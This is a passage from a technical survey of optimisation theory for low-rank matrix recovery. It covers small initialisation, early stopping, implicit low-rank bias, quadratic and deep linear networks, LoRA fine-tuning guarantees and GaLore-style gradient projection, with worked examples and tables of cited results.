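None of the counts depends on the search rank, but they grow steeply with $\kappa$. For $n=100$ and $r^*=2$, with constants set to 1, the counts for symmetric matrices range from 400 to 3,200 at $\kappa=1$. At $\kappa=2$ the smallest is 6,400, which is more than the 5,050 distinct entries in a symmetric 100 × 100 matrix.

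By comparison, the landscape theorem at $r=r^*$ allows any $\delta_{2r^*}$ below $1/2$. Small-start proofs need a smaller constant because, in the first phase, the eigenvalues of $M$ separate reliably only if $\delta\lVert X^*\rVert_F$ is well below $\sigma_{r^*}(X^*)$. Since $\lVert X^*\rVert_F$ can be as large as $\sqrt{r^*}\,\sigma_1(X^*)$, this requires $\delta$ to be below about $1/(\kappa\sqrt{r^*})$. Li and colleagues conjecture that a fixed constant is enough, but Ding and colleagues call removing the factor $\sqrt{r^*}$ a long-standing technical question, and it was still open when they wrote.

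The required starting scale is even further from practice. For a 50 × 50 matrix of spectral norm 1, again with constants set to 1, the theorem of Ding and colleagues requires $\alpha$ below about $10^{-27}$ at $\kappa=1$ and below about $10^{-275}$ at $\kappa=10$. They regard this requirement as mainly an artefact of the proof and use $10^{-6}$ in their sensing experiments.

### When to stop

The stopping time matters when there is noise. In the two-rate example, suppose noise keeps pushing the redundant entry at the same rate after the signal has reached full size. Starting from $10^{-6}$, the redundant singular value then takes about 1,000 more steps to reach 0.01. Starting from 0.001, it takes about 390, and starting from 0.1, it passes 0.01 before the signal reaches full size. The training loss keeps falling throughout, so this growth can't be detected from the loss.

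For noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and measurement matrices with entries of typical size 1, Ding and colleagues prove that some iterate satisfies

$$\lVert U_tU_t^{\top}-X^*\rVert_F^2\le C\,\sigma^2\kappa^2\,\frac{nr^*}{m}.$$

Earlier bounds for gradient descent from a good initialisation had $r$ in place of $r^*$. At full search rank ($r=n=50$) with $r^*=1$, the bounds differ by a factor of 50, ignoring $\kappa$ and logarithms.

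To find a good iterate, they set some measurements aside, run gradient descent on the others and keep the iterate that fits the held-out measurements best. If $D_t$ is the error of the $t$-th iterate, a fresh measurement has an expected squared residual of $\lVert D_t\rVert_F^2+\sigma^2$. The noise adds the same amount for every iterate, so the lowest held-out loss points to the lowest error. If every average held-out loss is within a fraction $\delta_{\mathrm{val}}$ of its expected value, the chosen iterate satisfies

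$$\lVert D_{\mathrm{chosen}}\rVert_F^2\le\frac{1+\delta_{\mathrm{val}}}{1-\delta_{\mathrm{val}}}\,\lVert D_{\mathrm{best}}\rVert_F^2+\frac{2\delta_{\mathrm{val}}}{1-\delta_{\mathrm{val}}}\,\sigma^2.$$

At $\delta_{\mathrm{val}}=0.1$, for example, the squared error is at most 1.22 times the best plus $0.22\,\sigma^2$.

Their test on 50 × 50 matrices used 900 measurements for training and 100 held out. They varied the true rank from 1 to 20 and the noise variance from 0.1 to 1, and ran 500 steps at search rank 50. The chosen iterates were nearly as accurate as the best ones, which the theorem does not predict. For the extra term to be comparable to the best error at true rank 1, $\delta_{\mathrm{val}}$ would have to be about $50/900$, which requires some 2,000 held-out measurements even with the constant set to 1. Selection probably works better than the theorem predicts because all iterates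 are evaluated against the same held-out noise. The random fluctuation of that noise shifts every loss by the same amount, so it cancels in comparisons between iterates, but the bound in the proof includes it in full.

Held-out measurements can also choose the stopping time in other models. *The power of small initialization in noisy low-tubal-rank tensor recovery* (2026) uses them for three-way arrays, where the best stopping time again depends on the unknown answer, and proves that the chosen iterate attains the same error bound as the ideal one. Ding and colleagues also applied the method to image denoising with a neural network, which fits a single noisy picture and eventually reproduces the noise. Holding out a tenth of the pixels selected an image with a signal-to-noise score of 30.15 decibels, against 30.20 for the best image in that run. The best image from training on all pixels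 reached 30.68, so setting pixels aside lowered the score more than imperfect stopping did.

### Removing columns after training

Instead of stopping early, one can train the large model and then delete its redundant columns. Descent can then continue at the true rank, which also avoids slow final convergence. However, column lengths alone do not always show which columns are redundant. For $X^*=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, the factor with rows $(1/\sqrt2,1/\sqrt2)$ and $(0,0)$ reproduces $X^*$ exactly, and its two columns are equally long. Deleting either column reduces the top-left entry of the recovered matrix from $1$ to $1/2$.

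Rajaraman and colleagues showed in 2023 that this happens to plain gradient descent in matrix sensing, where many columns can end up almost as long as the longest. They add a smooth version of the sum of column lengths to the loss. In the example, this sum is $\sqrt2$ for the factor above and 1 for $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, so the penalty is smaller for the factor with a zero column. They prove that, at approximate local minima of the penalised loss, deleting all columns shorter than an explicit threshold leaves exactly $r^*$ columns and a matrix close to $X^*$. Gradient descent started from the remaining columns converges linearly.

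Another remedy is to rotate the factor first, using its singular value decomposition to gather the signal into as few columns as possible. After small initialisation, the gap between the signal and redundant singular values is easy to see. In the two-rate example with $\alpha=10^{-6}$, the singular values of $UU^{\top}$ are 1 and about $10^{-11}$. The gap between the smallest signal component and the largest redundant one can be much smaller with noise or a poorly conditioned $X^*$.

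### Low norm or low rank

Under restricted isometry, $X^*$ is both the lowest-rank matrix that fits the data and the one with the smallest nuclear norm. We therefore cannot tell from the success of gradient descent in matrix sensing whether it favours low rank or small nuclear norm. In matrix completion the two solutions can differ, and in 2020 Razin and Cohen used this setting to argue that no norm explains the bias of gradient descent in general.

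Their example is a 2 × 2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries are both 1 and whose bottom-right entry is 0. The top-left entry $x$ is unobserved. Every value of $x$ fits, and the nuclear norm $\sqrt{x^2+4}$ is smallest at $x=0$. Start gradient flow with both factors equal to $\alpha I$. Because the data are symmetric, the factors stay equal, so their product has no negative eigenvalues and its determinant cannot be negative. If the current off-diagonal entry is $p$ and the bottom-right entry is $w$, then

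$$xw\ge p^2.$$

As the fit improves, $p$ tends to 1 and $w$ to 0, so $x$ must tend to infinity. It grows slowly, roughly like $(6t)^{1/3}$, and reaches about 18 at time 1,000. Every norm of the matrix also diverges, although a matrix of nuclear norm 2 fits the data perfectly.

The smaller eigenvalue, however, is at most $w$, so it tends to zero and the matrix gets arbitrarily close to rank one. No exact fit has rank one, because every exact fit has determinant $-1$. Razin and Cohen therefore suggest rank as a better explanation than any norm. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues cite further counterexamples to the nuclear-norm conjecture, and work that treats gradient flow from a small initialisation as a heuristic for minimising rank. Finding the lowest-rank fit is NP-hard in general, so gradient descent presumably either misses it on some problems or takes impractically long.

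## Neural networks whose training is a low-rank matrix problem

For a few kinds of network, training is exactly a factored low-rank problem, and the theorems about matrix sensing apply wherever their premises hold. The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. If unit $j$ has weight vector $u_j$ and the output is the sum over all $r$ units, the network computes

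$$\sum_{j=1}^{r}(u_j^{\top}x)^2=x^{\top}UU^{\top}x=\langle xx^{\top},UU^{\top}\rangle,$$

where the $u_j$ are the columns of $U$. For example, take $x=(1,2)$ and weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The units output 1 and 9, which add up to 10. The matrix $UU^{\top}$ has rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and its inner product with $xx^{\top}$ is also 10.

Each training example $x_i$ is therefore a measurement with $A_i=x_ix_i^{\top}$, and the width of the network is the search rank. If a "teacher" network of the same kind, with $r^*$ linearly independent weight vectors, generates the labels, $r^*$ is the true rank. Rotating the columns of $U$ leaves every output unchanged, so the data can determine the teacher's matrix but not its individual units. For this reason, *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) treats the matrix as the unknown.

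Weight decay also has an exact counterpart in the matrix problem, a nuclear-norm penalty on $UU^{\top}$, because $\lVert U\rVert_F^2 = \lVert UU^{\top}\rVert_*$. *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) uses this to turn the training of wide quadratic networks into convex matrix sensing, and derives formulas for the training and test error at the global minimum. For networks at least as wide as the input dimension, every second-order critical point is a global minimum.

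### Why squared units break restricted isometry

Suppose that the inputs are Gaussian with $n$ independent coordinates of variance one. For a symmetric error matrix $E$, the squared difference in output then averages

$$2\lVert E\rVert_F^2+(\operatorname{tr}E)^2.$$

The trace term already distorts distances, because a matrix $vv^{\top}$ of norm one gives 3, while a matrix of norm one and trace zero gives 2.

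A finite sample causes a worse problem. Let $E=x_1x_1^{\top}/\lVert x_1\rVert^2$, which has rank one and norm one. Its output on the first example is $\lVert x_1\rVert^2\approx n$, so that example alone adds about $n^2/m$ to the mean squared output. With $n=1{,}000$ and 25,000 examples, the addition is about 40, compared with an expected total of 3. *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization* (McRae, 2025) points out that keeping this addition bounded takes on the order of $n^2$ examples, about as many as the matrix has entries. Dense Gaussian measurements avoid the problem because each $A_i$ has full rank, and restricted isometry concerns only low-rank matrices.

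Li and colleagues work around this by changing the algorithm. They leave an example out of the gradient whenever the network's current output on it exceeds a threshold, which grows like the logarithm of the dimension. This removes outputs like the one of size $n$ above. For a low-rank error $E$, the remaining gradient is close to a multiple of

$$2E+\operatorname{tr}(E)\,I.$$

The identity term scales $U$ by $1-\eta c$, where $c=\lVert U\rVert_F^2-\lVert U^*\rVert_F^2$. Dividing $U$ by that factor after each step leaves the ordinary matrix-sensing update with a slightly different step size, so the earlier proof still applies. The algorithm requires $\lVert U^*\rVert_F^2$, but the average label is an estimate of it.

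Starting from an initialisation of scale $\alpha$, this method reaches a generalisation error of order $n\kappa\alpha$ with about $nr^{*5}\kappa^6$ examples, ignoring logarithms. That is $r^{*3}$ times the number needed with dense Gaussian measurements. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradient descent on the network.

A small initialisation still matters. In an experiment with $n=100$, $r^*=5$ and 2,500 examples, Li and colleagues started from the identity matrix instead. Both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent reduced the training error to about $10^{-7}$, but the test error remained large.

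### Landscapes that do not need restricted isometry

McRae analyses the unmodified least-squares loss by using a fact that general matrix sensing lacks. All squared outputs are non-negative, so redundant units cannot cancel one another. The proof splits the error into a low-rank part and a positive semidefinite part $E_2$, which may have any rank. Averaged over the examples, the output of $E_2$ is

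$$\Bigl\langle\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m x_ix_i^{\top},E_2\Bigr\rangle,$$

which is at least a constant times $\operatorname{tr}E_2$ once $m$ is a large enough multiple of $n$. A large redundant part therefore always produces a large output, and a lower isometry bound can hold even for high-rank errors. Dense measurements could not guarantee this with so few examples.

For noiseless labels and $m\ge C r^*n$, the theorem says that every second-order critical point gives the teacher's matrix if

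$$r\ge C'\Bigl(1+\frac{n\log n}{m}\Bigr)\frac{\operatorname{tr}X^*}{\sigma_{r^*}(X^*)}.$$

The last ratio is at most $\kappa r^*$. For a teacher with five equal eigenvalues it is 5, but for eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 it is 41. The guarantee also holds at every larger width, so extra rank cannot introduce a bad minimum here, as it did in the case described earlier. The number of examples is optimal up to a constant. McRae does not know whether the dependence on the eigenvalues is necessary.

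A teacher with one unit shows how width helps. Let $B$ be the largest eigenvalue of $\frac1m\sum_i y_ix_ix_i^{\top}$, divided by the squared length of the teacher's weight vector. It tends to 3 as the number of examples grows, but a few examples with large labels can push it much higher in a small sample. If the lower isometry bound holds with its ideal constants, McRae's condition simplifies to

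$$B<r+3.$$

A network with one unit thus tolerates values of $B$ up to 4, and one with three units up to 6. In simulations with $n=50$ and few examples per dimension, networks with three units recovered the teacher in all 100 trials, while networks with fewer units failed on some of the same problems.

None of these results gives a running time. McRae notes that the loss is not strongly convex near $X^*$ when $r>r^*$, and suggests preconditioning as a remedy. *Quotient Dynamics, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Positive Quadratic Networks* (2026) proves that gradient flow converges exponentially, but only from an initialization close to the teacher and at full column rank. The number of Gaussian examples it shows to be sufficient grows like $n^8$, which the paper does not claim is optimal.

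The most recent landscape theorem concerns a related network with two inputs $a$ and $b$, for example the features of a viewer and of a film:

$$\sum_{j=1}^r(u_j^{\top}a)(v_j^{\top}b)=\langle ab^{\top},UV^{\top}\rangle.$$

Restricted isometry fails here, as before, because the matrix $a_1b_1^{\top}$ gives a huge output on the first example. *Low-rank matrix recovery landscapes beyond RIP with application to rank-one measurements* (McRae, 2026) requires the upper isometry bound only on the tangent space at $X^*$. That space is fixed before the data are drawn, so no single example can produce such a huge output along a direction in it. The lower bound must still hold for every error $X-X^*$ with $X$ of rank at most $r$.

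If $a$ and $b$ are independent and well spread in all directions, then

$$m\ge C\,r\,(n_1+n_2)\log(n_1+n_2)$$

examples are enough for a benign landscape. In the noiseless case, this means that every second-order critical point gives $X^*$. The ratio of the two isometry constants must be below about 1.42, compared with 3 in the usual theorem at $r=r^*$, and the proof shows no benefit from a larger search rank.

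The theorem does not cover the quadratic network, where $a$ and $b$ are the same vector and the trace term prevents the measurements from being an isometry even on average. The 2025 theorem remains the relevant one for that case.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by $h$ weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. It computes a linear map $X=W_h\cdots W_2W_1$, so training it on linear measurements is matrix sensing with more than two factors. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) is the standard reference for the idea that extra depth strengthens the bias towards low rank.

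The effect is visible in a single singular direction. Suppose every layer contributes the same number $w$, so the singular value of the product is $\sigma=w^h$. If $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $\sigma$, gradient flow gives $w'=-g\,w^{h-1}$ and hence

$$\sigma'=-h\,\sigma^{2-2/h}\,g.$$

With one matrix, the speed does not depend on $\sigma$. With two, it is proportional to $\sigma$, as in the factored problems so far, and with three, it is proportional to $\sigma^{4/3}$. Small singular values therefore grow more slowly relative to large ones as depth increases.

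The table compares a signal direction, where $g=-1$, with a redundant one, where $g$ is $-0.1$ or $-0.5$. Both singular values start at $10^{-6}$, and the calculation leaves out the slowdown as the signal approaches full size.

| Weight matrices | Time until the signal reaches 1 | Redundant value then, $g=-0.1$ | Redundant value then, $g=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6.9 | $4.0\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
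| 3 | 99 | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | $7.8\times10^{-6}$ |
| 4 | 500 | $1.2\times10^{-6}$ | $4.0\times10^{-6}$ |

When the two rates are far apart, the second matrix provides nearly all the benefit. A third helps much more when the rates are close, which can happen with few measurements. But adding the third makes the wait depend on a power of the starting size instead of its logarithm, so very small starting values become impractical in deep networks.

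According to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), deep linear networks initialised with small weights can also recover a low-rank matrix from few measurements.

Adding layers multiplies the number of parameters, but most of them change in a trivial way during training. *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation* (2024) proves this by tracking input directions that the target $X^*$ maps to zero. Suppose every layer is an $n\times n$ matrix that starts as a small multiple of an orthogonal matrix, and the loss depends on every entry of $X^*$. The proof uses directions $v$ that satisfy $X^*v=0$ and that the initial network maps to outputs perpendicular to the columns of $X^*$. These are at most $2r^*$ linear conditions on $v$, so at least $n-2r^*$ independent directions satisfy them.

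Layer $l$ multiplies the length of such a direction by a number $\rho_l$ and passes it to the next layer. One gradient step with weight decay $\lambda$ changes that number to

$$\rho_l^+=\rho_l\Bigl(1-\eta\lambda-\eta\prod_{k\ne l}\rho_k^2\Bigr)$$

and does not rotate the direction. All $n-2r^*$ directions share the same $\rho_l$. In suitable fixed bases, training therefore changes only a block of size $2r^*\times2r^*$ and one extra number in each layer. For three layers with $n=100$ and $r^*=2$, that is 51 changing numbers instead of 30,000.

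This saving follows from the algebra for a fully observed target. With incomplete measurements, the gradient also contains errors in the ignored directions, so the invariance is no longer exact. *Efficient Compression of Overparameterized Deep Models through Low-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2023) also bases a compression method on the dynamics of deep linear networks.

### Low-rank adaptation as a factored model

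Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a widely used way to fine-tune a large pretrained network with little memory. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a low-rank change:

$$W=W_0+BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The change $X=BA$ is a factored matrix with search rank $r$. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, rank 8 reduces the number of trainable entries from 589,824 to 12,288. Training starts with $A$ random and $B$ zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as it did before.

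The factorisation is exact, but the loss as a function of $X$ is usually not least squares on linear measurements, because $X$ passes through the rest of the network. Theorems about LoRA either approximate the network by a linear function of $X$ or assume restricted curvature bounds for the true loss.

### LoRA in a linearised network

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, take the first route. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, each output of the network is approximately

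$$f_{W_0}(x)+\langle\nabla f_{W_0}(x),X\rangle.$$

The gradient $\nabla f_{W_0}(x)$ is fixed, so each output on each training example is one linear measurement of $X$. $N$ examples and $K$ outputs give $KN$ measurements. The loss can be any smooth convex function of the outputs, such as cross-entropy, and the theorems do not assume restricted isometry.

The existence of a low-rank minimiser is proved in this setting. If the loss, with or without a nuclear-norm penalty, has a minimiser at all, it has one whose rank $r$ satisfies

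$$\frac{r(r+1)}2\le KN.$$

To see why, we can represent $X$ as an off-diagonal block of a positive semidefinite matrix $Z$ of rank $r$. The symmetric matrices whose column space lies in that of $Z$ form a space of dimension $r(r+1)/2$. If this dimension exceeds $KN$, the space contains a nonzero matrix that can be added to $Z$ without changing any measurement. Moving $Z$ along this matrix keeps the loss at its minimum, and we can continue until a positive eigenvalue reaches zero, which lowers the rank. We can repeat this until $r(r+1)/2 \le KN$.

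If $r(r+1)/2>KN$, the landscape is benign after almost any small perturbation of the loss, as in the earlier theorem for search ranks beyond about $\sqrt{2m}$. At a full-rank critical point, a matrix built from the gradient and the perturbation would need at least $r$ zero eigenvalues. This imposes $r(r+1)/2$ conditions, but the data provide only $KN$ free numbers. The critical points are therefore rank-deficient, and any that satisfy the second-order condition are global minima.

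Ordinary LoRA training uses no perturbation, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. The theorem also guarantees only a good fit to the training data, since many different changes to the weights can attain the same training loss. Jang and colleagues separately show that, for a suitable penalty weight, the test loss exceeds its lowest attainable value by at most an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$ times the nuclear norm of the best change.

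The required rank is small for tiny datasets. With 32 examples and two outputs, there are 64 measurements, so rank 11 is enough. With 10,000 examples, the required rank rises to 200, far above the usual LoRA ranks of 4 to 16.

Jang and colleagues tested the 32-example case on six language tasks with a linearised version of RoBERTa-base, a language model. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same training loss. Similar tests on an image model and a speech model gave the same result.

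Jang and colleagues assume the linear approximation based on experiments by Malladi and colleagues, who found that it holds for many but not all language tasks with prompt-based fine-tuning.

### LoRA without linearisation

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025) drop the linear approximation in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails Loudly*. They assume that full fine-tuning with a nuclear-norm penalty has a global minimiser $X^*$ of rank $r^*\le r$. They also assume local versions of the restricted curvature bounds $\mu>0$ and $L<\infty$ within some distance $D$ of $X^*$.

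If $L/\mu<2$, every second-order critical point in that region is a global minimiser. This is the same limit that Ha and colleagues found for factored problems. If $L/\mu$ is larger, a spurious critical point $X$ may exist, but it must have full rank $r$ and satisfy

$$\sigma_r(X)\ge\frac{2\mu}{L}\,\sigma_{r^*}(X).$$

The weight matrix's smallest singular value therefore cannot be negligible, which users could in principle notice. If there are several weight matrices, at least one must have a non-negligible smallest singular value.

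Kim and colleagues also describe spurious solutions as large, but the theorem does not guarantee that. Its lower bound on their size is

$$\lVert X\rVert_F\ge\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i>r^*}\sigma_i(X)^2}{1-2\mu\,\sigma_{r^*}(X)/(L\,\sigma_r(X))}}-\lVert X^*\rVert_F,$$

which can be negative when $X$ is small. The diagonal counterexample of McRae and Zhang, described earlier, shows that this matters. At search rank 4 it satisfies all the premises without a penalty, but its spurious minimum has a Frobenius norm of 0.71, less than the true matrix's norm of 1.

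### Which premises hold in a real network

Kim and colleagues tested their premises by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on SST-2, a sentiment task, and a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a labelled image dataset. To test the premise about a low-rank minimiser, they ran full fine-tuning with different penalty weights and recorded the highest rank among the weight changes.

| SST-2: penalty weight | Highest rank | CIFAR-100: penalty weight | Highest rank |
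|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 749 | 0 | 752 |
| 0.001 | 107 | 0.0005 | 23 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.001 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.003 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 | 1 |

Without weight decay, the solutions had nearly full rank, so the premise failed for them at any practical LoRA rank. With enough weight decay, the premise is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because full fine-tuning of a nonconvex network may not end at a global minimiser. An extension of the theorem allows minimisers that are only approximately low-rank.

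The smoothness assumption is easy to satisfy. If the loss has continuous second derivatives, they are bounded on any bounded region, so $L$ is finite there. Networks with kinked activation functions need a separate argument.

Restricted strong convexity, which requires $\mu$ to be positive, is the doubtful premise. Kim and colleagues estimated both constants from 1,000 random samples within distance 5 of the solution, at penalty weight 0.01. The next table shows the weight matrix with the worst ratio, and its last column converts that ratio into the sign of failure that the theorem guarantees.

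| LoRA rank | $\mu$ | $L$ | $L/\mu$ | Lowest $\sigma_r/\sigma_{r^*}$ at a spurious point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0061 | 0.0492 | 8.0 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.0029 | 0.0539 | 18.7 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 0.0726 | 320.8 | 0.006 |
| 64 | −0.0445 | 0.3371 | none | none |

At rank 64 a sample gave negative curvature, so the premise is false there. The positive values at lower ranks are weaker evidence because random samples can miss the worst direction, so the true $\mu$ may be smaller and the true $L$ larger. At rank 32 the guarantee is also nearly vacuous, since a spurious point could have a smallest singular value of only 0.6 per cent of the $r^*$-th.

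In this experiment, increasing the search rank worsened these curvature ratios much faster than it relaxed the limit from matrix-sensing theory. If the true rank is 3, that limit, $1+2\sqrt{r/r^*}$, is 4.3 at search rank 8 and 7.5 at search rank 32.

### Why training usually succeeds anyway

LoRA training might avoid spurious solutions because it starts at $X=0$ and uses weight decay. Kim and colleagues support this with an experiment on SST-2 at rank 8. Training reached a low-rank solution from the standard start, but got stuck at a solution with high rank, large norm and poor test accuracy when it began from a large random start. It did not get stuck from smaller random starts.

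The theoretical arguments are weaker. The penalty implies that the nuclear norm of $X^*$ is at most the starting loss divided by $\lambda$. For a starting loss of 0.7 and $\lambda=0.01$, this bound is 70, which is too large to show that the start is within the distance of 5 at which the curvature was sampled.

Kim and colleagues also prove that if stochastic gradient descent with weight decay converges, its limit is close to a matrix of rank at most

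$$\frac{b\,\log(\varepsilon/4)}{\log(1-\eta\lambda)},$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $\varepsilon$ the relative error. For $b=32$, $\eta=\lambda=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 1.2 million, which says nothing about a matrix with 768 rows.

### Convergence speed and other adapters

In the experiments of Jang and colleagues, training converged faster at higher LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning. LoRA may avoid the slowdown that extra rank causes in factored gradient descent because it starts $A$ at random and $B$ at zero. Without weight decay, gradient flow preserves the imbalance $AA^{\top}-B^{\top}B$, as in matrix sensing, so the singular values of $A$ never fall below the smallest one at initialisation. Redundant directions can therefore vanish from the product $BA$ through the shrinking of $B$ alone. Weight decay gradually removes the imbalance, but it also shrinks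 redundant directions itself.

The same initialisation also affects preconditioning. The update for $B$ uses the inverse of $AA^{\top}$, which exists at the first step, but the update for $A$ uses the inverse of $B^{\top}B$, which does not. A preconditioned version of LoRA therefore needs damping, a pseudoinverse or a different initialisation.

Orthonormal factors would avoid the inverse. Wei and colleagues mention fine-tuning foundation models as an application of low-rank optimisation, but their experiments with direction–magnitude decomposition cover only matrix factorisation, sensing and completion. Their theorems also assume a quadratic loss, which a language model may not have. Shi and Ma did apply their method for steering towards less sensitive solutions to language models, and they describe the evidence that it makes LoRA fine-tuning more robust as preliminary.

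## Projection in the training of large networks

The guarantees for projected gradient descent in matrix sensing assume that the solution lies in a known set, that the projection onto that set is computable, that the loss has restricted curvature, and that a minimiser of the loss is itself low-dimensional. In deep learning, the word "projection" refers to several other operations, for which only some of these assumptions hold.

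| What the projection acts on | Known set | Computable projection | Restricted curvature | Low-dimensional minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no constraint on the weights | yes | not used | not needed |
| Search, in a random subspace | yes | yes | not established | only if the subspace meets the solution set |
| Search, in the steepest directions | changes at every step | yes, but slow | yes, within the subspace | no |
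| Weights, to low rank | yes | yes | not established | doubtful in pre-training |
| Weights, to orthogonal matrices | yes | yes | not established | not the aim |
| Image, by a trained network | only implicitly | approximately | assumed | assumed |

### Projecting the gradient

Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. For an $m\times n$ weight matrix, that is $2mn$ extra numbers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, reduce this memory by running Adam on a compressed gradient. If $m\le n$, the method works as follows:

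1. Every $T$ steps, compute the singular value decomposition of the current minibatch gradient $G$ and store its leading $r$ left singular vectors as the columns of $P$.
2. At every step, compress the gradient to the $r\times n$ matrix $R=P^{\top}G$.
3. Run Adam on $R$, which produces an $r\times n$ update $N$.
4. Replace $W$ by $W-\eta\alpha PN$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale factor.

Storage is now $mr$ numbers for $P$ and $2nr$ for the averages. For a 2048 × 2048 matrix with $r=512$, the total is 3.1 million numbers instead of 8.4 million.

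Training LLaMA 7B, a language model with seven billion weights, takes at least 58 GB of memory with ordinary Adam, including 14 GB for the weights. GaLore combined with an 8-bit version of Adam needs 22 GB, which fits on a single consumer graphics card. Compared with 8-bit Adam alone, the projection saves 9.6 GB. Updating each layer as soon as its gradient is ready saves another 13.5 GB, because the program never holds all gradients at once.

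The next table gives the perplexity that Zhao and colleagues measured after pre-training models of four sizes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. ReLoRA, a variant of LoRA, periodically merges the low-rank change into the frozen weights and starts a new one.

| Method | 60M weights | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 34.06 | 25.08 | 18.80 | 15.56 |
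| GaLore | 34.88 | 25.36 | 18.95 | 15.64 |
| LoRA | 34.99 | 33.92 | 25.58 | 19.21 |
| ReLoRA | 37.04 | 29.37 | 29.08 | 18.33 |
| Low-rank weights, $W=BA$ | 78.18 | 45.51 | 37.41 | 142.53 |

GaLore does much better than the method in the last row because it does not constrain the weights. Projected gradient descent truncates the matrix after the gradient step, so the iterate always has rank at most $r$. GaLore truncates the step and adds it to a matrix that already has full rank. The change within one period has rank at most $r$, but the changes from successive periods add up. With $r=512$ and 2048 rows, four periods are enough for a full-rank change.

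The original paper's theory is weaker than its experimental results. Zhao and colleagues prove, under conditions on the curvature, that the compressed gradient tends to zero if $P$ never changes. The discarded part of the gradient can stay large, as it did for the tangent-first method in matrix sensing. They also argue that gradients become low-rank during training, but their general bound on the stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm) is $n/2$. For a square matrix, that is half of full rank, whereas most of their pre-training runs use a third or a quarter of full rank.

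### When noise chooses the subspace

*Subspace Optimization for Large Language Models with Convergence Guarantees* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that GaLore can fail to converge. A 2 × 2 example with loss $\tfrac12(X_{11}-1)^2$ shows how. Each minibatch adds $+2$ or $-2$ at random to the bottom-right entry of the gradient, so the minibatch gradient at the zero matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(-1,\pm2)$. With $r=1$, the decomposition picks the second direction because 2 exceeds 1, and the compressed gradient contains only noise. The top-left entry of $X$ therefore stays at zero however long training lasts.

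Their theorem uses a larger version of this problem. For every rank below full rank, every refresh interval and every optimiser that acts on the compressed gradient, the squared gradient norm stays above a fixed positive number. Real noise is rarely so unfavourable, but it does outweigh the true gradient near a minimum, where the latter vanishes.

GaLore converges if the gradients are exact, if the noise is equally strong in all directions, or if the batch used for the decomposition grows like the square root of the number of steps. Ordinary language-model training meets none of these conditions, so He and colleagues replace the leading singular vectors with a random subspace. In the 2 × 2 example, a random direction retains half of the true gradient on average, so the top-left entry moves towards 1.

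This method, GoLore, converges at the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate as full training, where $T$ is now the total number of steps. The theorem covers gradient descent with momentum, not Adam, and its bound has a large constant. If $r$ is a quarter of the smaller matrix dimension, the main noise term in the bound is about 11 times as large as at full rank, and offsetting that takes 128 times as many steps.

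In practice, He and colleagues use GaLore for most of training and switch to random subspaces near the end. On eight language tasks with RoBERTa-base, switching for the last 20 per cent of training raised the average score from 85.77 to 86.03. Full fine-tuning scored 86.15.

Pan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Gradient Low-Rank Projection*, keep the leading singular vectors and correct the bias instead. In each period, a block of weights receives one of two updates:

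$$\frac{1}{1-q}\,PP^{\top}G\ \text{ with probability }1-q,\qquad \frac1q\,(G-PP^{\top}G)\ \text{ with probability }q.$$

The average is exactly $G$ for any $P$. The method builds on Muon, an optimiser that sets the nonzero singular values of the averaged gradient to one, and it keeps Muon's convergence rate. In pre-training, its overall accuracy was 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points higher than that of full training with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Part of that gain may come from Muon, which beats AdamW on some large tasks without any projection.

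### Is there a subspace to track?

GaLore's original justification was that the gradient's leading subspace changes slowly. Thomas (2026) tested this in *No Subspace to Track* on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with $r=128$. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means orthogonal, the subspaces from two halves of the same batch were 0.725 apart. Subspaces from before and after a full refresh interval were 0.742 apart, so nearly all the apparent movement was sampling noise. Only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the number was about 21.

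The cause is the same instability that affects truncation in matrix sensing when singular values are nearly tied. In these gradients, the 128th singular value is only about 0.5 per cent larger than the 129th, so the cut falls among many nearly tied directions. A larger batch does not create a clear gap, because much of the tail is real signal.

GaLore still works because the choice among nearly tied directions hardly affects how much of the gradient it captures. In a model with one billion weights, the projection kept 67 to 73 per cent of the squared gradient throughout training. The choice matters more when recovering a low-rank matrix, because the retained directions are what the method is meant to find.

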